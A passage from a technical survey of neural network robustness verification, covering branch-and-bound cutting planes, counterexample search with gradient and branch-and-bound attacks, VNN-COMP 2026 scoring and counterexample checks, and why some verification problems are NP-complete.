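Finding useful cuts is harder. GCP-CROWN gets them from a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, which works well only on small networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) compared GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN. On a benchmark of 30 problems, GCP-CROWN proved 25 and β-CROWN proved 20. But the cuts gave no advantage on two benchmarks whose networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Both verifiers proved 119 problems on the first, and on the second GCP-CROWN proved 134 and β-CROWN proved 135. On large networks, the solver may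 reach the time limit without returning any cuts.

### Cuts from subproblems already proved

Zhou and colleagues propose a method called BICCOS, which takes its cuts from the search itself. Ordinary branch and bound discards a proved subproblem and makes no further use of it. BICCOS records which combination of phases it has ruled out, using the variables from the mixed-integer encoding, where a_i is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the proved subproblem had the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

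(sum of a_i over P) − (sum of a_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. For example, if the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the cut is a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

Unlike h1 + h2 ≤ 2, such a cut can exclude real inputs. But the verifier has already proved that those inputs have a positive margin, so the cut never excludes a counterexample.

The cut has no effect in the tree it came from, because the splits there already ensure that every remaining subproblem has neuron 1 or neuron 3 active. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by cancelling splits that contributed little to the bound and recomputing the bound. If the bound is still positive, the remaining splits are enough for the proof, and the shorter cut excludes more combinations of neuron phases. BICCOS also explores subproblems near the root first, since they involve fewer splits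 and produce shorter cuts.

Before the main search, BICCOS can also build several shallow trees with different splits and share the cuts among them. On the small network, two trees with one split each are enough. Splitting h1 in one tree proves the branch where h1 is inactive, which gives the cut a1 ≥ 1. Splitting h2 in the other gives a2 ≥ 1 in the same way. With both cuts, the relaxation sets h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, so the margin is 2.5 − 2x1, which is at least 0.5.

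The table shows certified accuracy for four networks, with a time limit of 200 seconds per image. The last column is the upper limit set by attacks. The previous section gave β-CROWN's results for two of these networks, the digit classifier and the larger CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
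| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network, different training | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

On the larger CIFAR-10 network, BICCOS reduced the share of undecided images, those that could be robust but had no proof, from 17.5% to 10.5%. A simpler version of BICCOS proved 76.5% of the digit images robust, which is the upper limit, so no image was left undecided. BICCOS also helped on the two benchmarks with very large networks, where it proved 125 and 140 problems.

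Cuts do not always reduce the number of subproblems. On the first of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the average fell from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 9,900 with BICCOS. On another network, it rose from about 1,600 to 10,100. BICCOS verified more images on that network (56.0% compared with 51.0%), which may explain part of the rise because harder images need more subproblems.

Davis and Wu shorten cuts further by finding how neurons' phases depend on one another. Before the search, their method fixes each unstable neuron in each phase, runs a quick bounding pass, and records which other phases this forces. In the earlier example with pre-activations 2x1 and x1 − x2, where x2 is never negative, making the first neuron inactive forces the second to be inactive too. A cut that lists both phases can therefore drop the second. The verifier can also discard, without computing a bound, any subproblem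 whose phases contradict these records.

In Marabou, this raised the number of digit problems proved robust by 34%, from 102 to 137. On a set of language-processing networks, it proved 24 more problems but found 21 fewer counterexamples, because it changed the order of the search. The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, at one to four more proofs per benchmark.

### Learning from conflicts

Verifiers based on logic solvers can store the same information in clauses. NeuralSAT, for example, treats each neuron's phase as a true-or-false variable. When the solver finds that some combination of phases cannot contain a counterexample, it learns a clause that forbids the combination. If a clause forbids neurons 1 and 3 from both being inactive, a split that makes neuron 1 inactive also forces neuron 3 to be active. Zhou and colleagues point out that a cut, unlike a clause, can raise the bound on a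 subproblem even before the search there has split any of the neurons in the cut.

Clauses can also save work across related problems. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clauses from one run and loads them into the next. This is sound if the new input region lies inside the old one, because a combination with no counterexample in the larger region has none in the smaller one.

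Reusing clauses from a smaller ε at a larger one can give a wrong verdict. At ε = 1, the small network has no counterexample with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. At ε = 1.3, the input (1.3, −1.3) satisfies that condition and is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.1. A verifier that reused all its clauses from ε = 1 would miss every counterexample at ε = 1.3 and wrongly return ROBUST.

Verifiers commonly reuse clauses when searching for the largest radius at which a network is robust. Binary search tries a smaller radius after each counterexample and a larger one after each proof, so the reusable clauses come from runs that found a counterexample or timed out. Elsaleh and colleagues ran this search in Marabou on 1,000 digit images. Reusing clauses reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of searches finished from 160 to 185. The time saving was proportionally larger when they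 repeatedly split the input region of hard problems into smaller boxes, each of which inherited the clauses of the box it came from. On 491 problems about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.

### Clipping the input region

A verifier can also tighten its bounds with inequalities it has already computed. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) applies them to the loose bounds that β-CROWN keeps for most hidden neurons after a split.

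A verifier can use the lower bound on the margin to clip the input box. For the small network at ε = 1, the margin is at least 0.5 − x1, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can ignore the rest of the square. On the remaining box, with x1 between 0.5 and 1, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2] and their upper lines are 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the lines gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the margin is at least 0.1. This proves the network robust, again without a split. At ε = 1.2, where the true minimum margin is only 0.1, clipping the box four times gives the same verdict.

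The paper calls this relaxed clipping. A simple formula gives the new box for each inequality, and the smaller box helps tighten the limits on every neuron. In one example, updating the neurons' limits this way took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for running bound propagation again.

Some inequalities do not shrink the box. For example, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts the square in half diagonally, but x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping applies such a condition directly to each neuron's limits. If another neuron has pre-activation 2x1 + x2, its upper limit falls from 3 to 1, which occurs at (1, −1). Complete clipping finds this limit with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does, but without gradient ascent. For a single condition, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier, so the method can find the best value exactly by sorting the points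 where the slope changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations. Accuracy was similar, but clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and the solver took 2.47 seconds. Across their benchmarks, the two forms of clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% in the best case.

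### Skipping subproblems along a path

Even with good splits and tight bounds, a search spends much of its time on subproblems it cannot discard. If a path from the root needs 30 splits before the bound turns positive, the verifier computes a negative bound at every step before the last. BMiner, which Ren and colleagues published in July 2026, splits several neurons at once to skip some of these steps.

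The simpler version of BMiner tries depths that double each time, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, until the bound is positive. It then uses binary search to find the shallowest depth with a positive bound. The other version, which Ren and colleagues call gradient-based, extrapolates from the bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after two splits, each split has raised the bound by 0.5 on average, so BMiner tries depth 8 next. It corrects the estimate if that depth is too shallow or too deep.

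Suppose the bound first turns positive at depth 5. The verifier discards that subproblem and adds five others to the queue. Each follows the path for zero to four splits, then takes the opposite phase at the next one. Together with the discarded subproblem, these five cover the whole subproblem the path started from, so the usual argument for a ROBUST verdict still applies. A positive bound at depth 8 would also be a valid proof, but would add eight subproblems to the queue instead of five.

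Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on 500 problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using five networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The gradient-based version reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On individual problems, it ranged from 44.7% faster to 16.7% slower. The doubling version reduced the average time by only about 4%.

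The savings come from long paths. In one problem, on paths with 16 to 40 splits, the gradient-based version computed 6.3 bounds on average and the doubling version computed 11.2. When most paths in a tree are much shorter, an ordinary search already needs few bounds. BMiner is slower on some of these problems because it sometimes jumps too far and has to search back.

### Why a bound can fall after a split

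BMiner works best if the bound rises steadily along each path. With the triangle linear program, the bound never falls, because splitting a neuron only removes points from the relaxation. The bound can fall in α,β-CROWN because the slopes change (see the section on linear bounds).

Tighter limits on a neuron's input can loosen the lower bound on its output. With limits [−2, 1.9], CROWN's rule gives the lower line a slope of 0, so the lower bound is 0. If a split narrows the limits to [−1.8, 1.9], the rule changes the slope to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1.8.

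Optimised bounds can also fall after a split if gradient ascent stops early. For the margin 2 − (2x1 + x2) + 3 ReLU(x1 + x2) from the previous section, a lower slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 1, before any split. After the split, in the branch with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the bound rises from −1 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1. If the verifier starts at β = 0 and stops at β = 0.5, the split has lowered the bound from 1 to 0.

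Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along 72.3% to 98.8% of paths in α,β-CROWN's trees, depending on the network. The lowest figure came from a digit classifier with four hidden layers, which also had the largest trees. The measure is strict, because one drop near the root excludes every path below it. After 69.1% to 99.7% of drops, the next split raised the bound above its level before the drop. BMiner's speed was similar on paths with and without drops.

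A drop in the lower bound after a split wastes time but cannot make a proof invalid, because the looser bound is still correct. The bound from before the split also remains valid for both parts. A related technique deduces that a neuron active in both branches of a trial split must be active in the whole subproblem. Davis and colleagues used this deduction in Marabou but considered it unsound in α,β-CROWN, because bounds there can become looser. Davis and Wu, who both worked on the earlier paper, later used such deductions in α,β-CROWN and proved them sound. Their proof requires only that each bound be valid, even if it is looser.

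### Processing subproblems in batches

The other way to save time is to process more subproblems at once. Bounding a subproblem mostly involves multiplying by the network's weight matrices, which are the same for every subproblem. Only the neurons' limits, the fixed phases and the values of α and β differ. A verifier can therefore stack these values and use a graphics processor to bound hundreds or thousands of subproblems together.

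At each step, the verifier takes a batch of n subproblems from the queue, splits each one in two, computes all 2n bounds in parallel, and returns those with negative bounds to the queue. Batching doesn't change the number of subproblems, but each takes far less time. A batch is only full when the queue holds at least n subproblems, so batching helps less near the root or on problems with small trees.

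Batching also makes cuts harder to use, because each subproblem in a batch has different phases fixed and rewriting the cuts for each one would be slow. The original GCP-CROWN formulas did not account for cuts that contain phases already fixed by a split, so they could give incorrect results. BICCOS extends the formulas to handle these cuts, so all subproblems can safely share one list.

BMiner fits less easily into this scheme because each jump along a path depends on the previous bound. A verifier could still search many paths at once, but Ren and colleagues tested BMiner on CPUs and left GPUs to future work. Their savings of 17% to 30% may therefore not carry over to α,β-CROWN when it runs at full speed.

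### What faster search does to the verdicts

None of these methods can change a correct verdict, because the smallest margin m\* depends only on the network and the region. Splits, valid cuts, clauses and clipping never remove a counterexample, and a NONROBUST verdict still requires one. Two correct verifiers can therefore give different answers only if at least one returns UNKNOWN.

A faster search reduces the share of UNKNOWN verdicts, but often by less than the time savings suggest. If a verifier needs 20% less time, the only additional problems it can solve are those that used to take between 1 and 1.25 times the time limit. If solving times range from under a second to many hours, few problems fall in that range. This may be why lookahead solved only two more problems in α,β-CROWN. In the BMiner tests, the gradient-based version decided 385 of the 500 problems and left 115 UNKNOWN, while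 α,β-CROWN decided 371 and left 129 UNKNOWN.

The average time per proved image can rise while the share of UNKNOWN verdicts falls. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, BICCOS averaged 17.8 seconds and β-CROWN 6.4 seconds. BICCOS proved more images, and the additional ones were hard enough to raise the average.

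## What does it take to return NONROBUST?

A NONROBUST verdict requires a counterexample. A negative lower bound on the margin is not enough, because the violation may exist only in the relaxation.

### Where the bound is lowest

For the small network at radius ε, the linear bound on the margin over B reaches its minimum, 2.5 − 3ε, on the edge of the square where x1 = ε. The network's real margin on that edge is 2.5 − 2ε, which is also the smallest margin in the square.

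| ε | Lowest value of the linear bound | Real margin at (ε, 0) | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | ROBUST |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | ROBUST |
| 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 | ROBUST |
| 1.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 | NONROBUST |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | NONROBUST |

The bound is −1.1 at ε = 1, where the network is robust, and −1.4 at ε = 1.5, where (1.5, 0) is a true counterexample. A negative bound therefore doesn't prove that the network is nonrobust, and the size of the bound is a poor guide too.

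A spurious counterexample is a point that violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, run the network at a corner of the input box where the linear bound is lowest. At ε = 1 the bound is 0.5 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. Because the bound does not depend on x2, their rule sets x2 to its lowest value, which gives (1, −1), another point on the same edge. Bound propagation has already produced the bound's coefficients, so the test takes only one run of the network.

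If the test fails, the spurious point still shows where the relaxation is loose. At (1, −1) the pre-activations are 0 and 2. The upper line for h1 gives 1 although the neuron outputs 0, while the line for h2 gives the exact output, 2. The error for h1 therefore accounts for the entire difference between the bound of −0.5 and the real margin of 0.5.

Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, uses these errors to choose splits. It multiplies each neuron's error at the spurious point by the size of its coefficient and splits the neuron with the highest product. It skips neurons with positive coefficients because α-CROWN can already adjust their lower lines. A neuron with a wider interval can have a smaller error at the point. In one of their examples, a neuron with limits [−2, 18] has an error of 1 at z = 8, and a neuron with limits [−4, 4] has an error of 2 at z = 0.

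On one CIFAR-10 network, DRG-BaB needed an average of 8 branches, compared with 1,699 for BaBSR. On another it needed 52,884, compared with 33,533, because a few hard problems produced much larger trees. FSB, which tests splits before making them, needed the fewest branches on all four networks. The location of the spurious point was still informative. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input box instead, DRG-BaB's average on the second network rose further, to 79,847.

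### Projected gradient descent

A verifier can also search for a counterexample directly, without using a relaxation. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard attack. In the form that suits a verifier, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting input in the region.
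2. Compute the gradient of the margin, which gives the direction in which each coordinate raises or lowers it.
3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step s in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Move any coordinate that has left the region back to the nearest edge.
5. Run the network. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and report the input.
6. Otherwise repeat from step 2. After a set number of steps, restart from another random input.

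Steps 3 and 4 together are

x ← Π(x − s · sign(∇m(x)))

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin and Π moves a point back into the region. Mądry and colleagues increase a training loss instead of lowering the margin, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

In the small network at ε = 1.5, an attack with s = 0.5 starts at (0.1, 0). Both hidden neurons are active there, so the margin over B is 2.5 − 2x1, and the attack increases x1 to lower it. x1 moves to 0.6, then 1.1, then 1.6, which step 4 reduces to 1.5. The margins at these four points are 2.3, 1.3, 0.3 and −0.5. The last margin is negative, so the third update produces a counterexample.

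An attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) fails because both neurons are inactive there. The margin is constant at 2.5, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The same happens throughout the quarter of the square where both pre-activations are negative. From almost anywhere else, the attack reaches a counterexample if it has enough steps. Restarts therefore help much more than extra steps, because ten independent random starts would all land in the zero-gradient quarter only about once in a million attempts. An attack that starts at the reference input, (0, 0), doesn't move either if the software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, as is usual.

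*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes a verifier that first runs a ten-step attack. If this fails, it runs 128 more attacks in parallel on a GPU, which try to lower the smallest margin over any rival. Most start at random inputs, but two start at the corners where all coordinates are at their lowest or all are at their highest. For the small network, the highest corner, (1.5, 1.5), is already a counterexample.

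On real networks, the attack can end at many different points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the end points were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and one such point is enough to make a network nonrobust.

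### Why verifiers attack first

An attack step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, and one successful attack is enough to return NONROBUST. On a nonrobust network, branch and bound alone can never discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample, so it keeps splitting until it finds one or runs out of time.

Many verifiers therefore attack before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack was enough for most of the violations found in that competition, while most of the proofs needed more than a single bound.

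A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. On the small network, an attack from (−0.5, 0) fails at ε = 1 because there is no counterexample, and fails at ε = 1.5 because it gets stuck before reaching one. The attack's output is the same in both cases, so a verifier cannot discard a subproblem because an attack on it failed, however many restarts the attack used. *SoundnessBench* includes networks trained so that attacks miss known counterexamples.

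Some tools nevertheless return a verdict when their search finds no counterexample. SobolBox, another competition entry, samples inputs, then refines the most promising ones, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range of outputs may be wider than the range SobolBox found.

### Searching the branching tree

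Gradient attacks search over inputs, while *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches over activation patterns. Within one pattern, a linear program finds the lowest margin exactly, without getting stuck in a local minimum.

BaB-Attack uses the same tree as a verifier but explores it differently. Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the lowest bound next, which produces a wide, shallow tree. Counterexamples are easier to find deep in the tree because few phases are left to choose there. BaB-Attack therefore splits several neurons at once, bounds all the resulting subproblems on a GPU and discards those with positive bounds. It draws a limited number of the rest at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and repeats the process on them. It then passes promising subproblems to a mixed-integer solver.

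A parallel search starts from near misses, which are inputs with small positive margins that ordinary attacks found. It takes the activation pattern of one near miss, frees the neurons whose phases differ most among the near misses, and uses the solver to search for a better combination of phases. BaB-Attack also uses the near misses to narrow the search from the top of the tree, by fixing phases that nearly all of them share.

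The 2022 experiments used six image classifiers trained on attacked images. They covered only hard cases, where α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness and strong attacks had failed. Those attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection, and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each. The time limit was one hour per image.

| Network | Hard images | Mixed-integer solver alone | BaB-Attack |
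|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits, B | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, D | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, E | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

The last two columns give the number of images for which each method found a counterexample. BaB-Attack was also faster. On network B, it averaged 167 seconds per success, compared with 2,210 for the solver. Without the search that starts from the near misses, BaB-Attack found 10 counterexamples on that network instead of 32.

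In total, BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 images that had withstood hundreds of restarts. On network A, at least 20 of the 47 hard images were nonrobust, so inferring robustness from the failed attacks would have been wrong for those images. But the 88 images were under 3% of the 3,200 hard images, and nearly all the others remained UNKNOWN. Verifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these may be easier to decide now. Zhang's slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* list the method as part of α,β-CROWN.

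A verifier can also look for counterexamples by choosing which subproblems to visit first. Oliva (Guanqin Zhang et al., 2025) prioritizes subproblems that are deep in the tree and have very negative bounds. Few relaxed neurons remain in these deep subproblems, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real violation. Oliva still tests each candidate on the network before it reports a violation.

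With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the greedy version of Oliva decided 539 of 690 image problems. An ordinary search that used the same bounds and splitting rule but took subproblems in the order they arose decided 276. When a network is robust, both searches have to work through the same tree, so the gain must come from reaching counterexamples sooner. α,β-CROWN decided 307, but it relies on GPUs for much of its speed, and the tests ran on an eight-core CPU.

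### Checking a counterexample

To check a counterexample, one confirms that the input lies in the region, runs the network on it and compares the scores. VNN-COMP depends on this check because the organisers usually don't know the correct verdict in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule for the previous year, when the organisers already ignored the output scores that tools submitted and recomputed them from the inputs.

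Rounding makes the check harder near a class boundary. Two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different scores, for example because they add numbers in a different order. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the input limits enlarges the input region, which changes the problem.

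Suppose ε is 1.24999 for the small network and the tolerance is 0.0001. The smallest margin in the region is 0.00002, so the network is robust and "unsat" is correct. The input (1.25005, 0) lies just outside the region but within the tolerance, and its margin is −0.0001. Under the older rule, a tool could submit this input as a counterexample, and the organisers would have had to accept both "sat" and "unsat" as correct answers to the same problem.

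The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, remove the tolerance on inputs. The submitted input must satisfy the original specification exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed environment, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, and sort the result into one of these classes:

- **CORRECT:** the recomputed scores satisfy the definition of a violation exactly.
- **CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE:** the scores satisfy it only within an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴.
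- **INCORRECT:** the counterexample fails even with this tolerance.

In the example, the input (1.25005, 0) now fails because it is outside the region. The input (1.24999, 0) is inside, and its margin of 0.00002 puts it in the tolerance class. A tool that submits it gets full points even though the network is robust. However, tools that answered "unsat", which is correct here, no longer lose points because of a result in this class.

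The fixed environment makes the check repeatable, but the arithmetic is still rounded. Ladner and colleagues note that an input extremely close to a boundary could pass in one environment and fail in another. For such inputs, the check establishes what one program computes, which may differ from the result in exact arithmetic.

### The Agate case

An invalid counterexample does not show that the network is robust. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, ran a simple attack alongside interval bounds and input splitting in the 2026 competition. A late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples produced invalid inputs. The organisers counted 955 of Agate's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample. They credited it with 254 proofs and no violations, and it finished last with a score of 0.

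Shriver says the bug contributed to the poor result and that he has since fixed it. The count doesn't show how many of the 955 answers were wrong about the network, because the attack may have found real counterexamples that the output code then corrupted. But nobody can confirm a violation from an input that fails the check, so without a valid replacement the verdict is no better than UNKNOWN.

### Counterexamples that a person would accept

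A counterexample can pass every check even though the network's prediction is reasonable. Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample a false positive when the network's label is one that an expert would allow for the altered image. In their example, the original image is a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6. α,β-CROWN returns a slightly altered version that the network classifies as 6, and a person could read it that way too.

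To estimate how common these cases are, they replaced the expert with a group of other classifiers, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as allowed if about 30% of the group chose it. By this test, 48 of the 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for one digit network were false positives, as were 12 of the 615 (about 2%) for one CIFAR-10 network. They then inspected these counterexamples by hand and found more. Their corrected counts come to 79 for the digit network, or 11.4%, and 35 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 5.7%. (The paper gives 12.86% for the digit network, which does not match its own counts.)

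A verdict concerns the stated region and property. If the property requires every input within ε to receive the same class, the altered 0 violates it, whatever a person sees in the image, so NONROBUST is correct. The region or property may still have been a poor choice for that image. Afzal and colleagues conclude that standard local robustness can be too strict, because verifiers fail to certify networks that an expert would trust.

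In their remedy, the verifier first collects the labels that the group of classifiers allows for the original image, then looks for an input to which the network gives any other label. If A and B were both allowed in the small network at ε = 1.5, only an input labelled C would be a counterexample. A always scores 2.5 higher than C, so the verdict would change from NONROBUST to ROBUST without any change to the network.

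On the digit network, the new property reduced the share of false positives to 3.2% but changed few verdicts. The number of images with a counterexample fell from 695 to 682, and the number proved robust rose from 294 to 307. Most images whose first counterexample looked like a reasonable mistake must therefore have had another that violated the new property. The new verdicts also depend on the other classifiers, because the property allows the network to make a mistake on an image if several of them make the same one.

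## Where do UNKNOWN verdicts come from?

A verifier may return UNKNOWN because its bound was too loose, because it ran out of time or memory, or because it met an operation its software cannot handle. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, 13 tools attempted the same problems under the same limits, so the results show how often verifiers return UNKNOWN.

### The 2026 competition

Each problem, or instance, has a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups called benchmarks. Many instances concerned the robustness of image classifiers, and others involved collision avoidance, power grids or aircraft maintenance. The time limits averaged about 141 seconds, and the tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost.

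A correct answer earns 10 points, an UNKNOWN earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time (150 out of 160). On the SoundnessBench instances, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, and scored 440 points. Vibecheck gave only 53 correct answers but scored 530, because it left the other seven instances undecided.

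The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points. A correct answer in the smallest benchmark, with 12 instances, was therefore worth about 90 times as much as one in the largest, with 1,080. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark received 0 for it. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on the largest benchmark but scored 0, because the organisers counted 86 others as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Tools received no bonus for speed, so there was no advantage in abandoning an instance before the time limit.

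α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 decided instances and no incorrect answers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote most of the program. PyRAT was third with 2,679.

The results that Ladner and colleagues report for each benchmark show where α,β-CROWN's 208 undecided instances were:

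| Benchmark | Instances | Undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 |
| CORA (small images, short time limit) | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 9 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 6 |
| Three others | 190 | 3 |
| Thirteen others | 2,166 | 0 |

SoundnessBench is not in the table because α,β-CROWN answered all 60 of its instances, one of them wrongly.

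### Stopping after one bound

The results of SuperSimple, which gives up after an attack and two linear bounds, show what happens without branching.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances on small collision-avoidance networks. SuperSimple proved 54 properties and found counterexamples to 38, leaving 94 undecided. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided every instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so 85 of the properties SuperSimple left undecided were true and 9 were false. A longer time limit would not have changed SuperSimple's results, because it has no further method to run once its bounds fail.

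How much branching helps depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 14 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |

On the malware classifiers, a single bound was almost always enough. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 because the benchmark's designers had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

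### Running out of time

A verifier that branches can keep improving its bounds only until its time runs out. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers and allows 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 instances and refuted 33, leaving 40 (20%) undecided, and no other tool left fewer. The benchmark's filtering selects difficult instances, so the undecided share would be lower for ordinary test images.

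A longer time limit may not let the verifier decide many more instances. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran an earlier version of α,β-CROWN on 500 CIFAR-100 instances with a limit of 600 seconds, and it decided 361 of them. The 139 undecided runs took about 23 of the 24.7 hours of computing time, so the decided ones took only about 16 seconds each on average.

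The time limit still affects the number of UNKNOWN verdicts. The CORA benchmark allowed only about 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification. On one ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT proved the property in 2.1 seconds, NNV in 64.8 and ACT in 99.3. With a one-minute limit, NNV and ACT would have returned UNKNOWN.

Better methods can prevent more UNKNOWN verdicts than longer time limits. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now decide all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each.

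### Why some problems are hard for every known method

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the solver Reluplex and proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if there is a fast way to check a proposed "yes" answer. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because, given a proposed activation pattern, a linear program can quickly check whether that pattern contains a counterexample. Translating logic puzzles into networks shows that the problem is also as hard as any in NP.

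The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three different variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, turns such puzzles into networks with one hidden layer, using building blocks inspired by the Reluplex paper. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons. Here is one construction of that size, in which each variable is an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

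- **One neuron per clause.** It computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms), where "not r" counts as 1 − r. For "p or q or not r" this is ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- **Two neurons per variable.** Together they give t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The margin is the sum of all the clause neurons and all the distances t(x), minus 0.5. The input region is the box of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5.

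If some assignment makes every clause true, the clause neurons and the distances are all 0 there, so the margin is −0.5 and the assignment is a counterexample.

If no assignment satisfies every clause, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. For any input, let d be the sum of its distances. Rounding every coordinate to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Before rounding, each term in that clause equaled its variable's distance, so the three terms add up to at most d and the clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − d. Adding the distances gives at least 1, and subtracting 0.5 leaves a margin of at least 0.5.

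The network is therefore robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that decided every such network quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. No one knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The construction uses a network with only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not depend on depth. It does not come from inputs near a class boundary either, because the smallest margin is always at least 0.5 away from zero. Even an estimate of the smallest margin with an error below 0.5 would therefore solve the puzzle.

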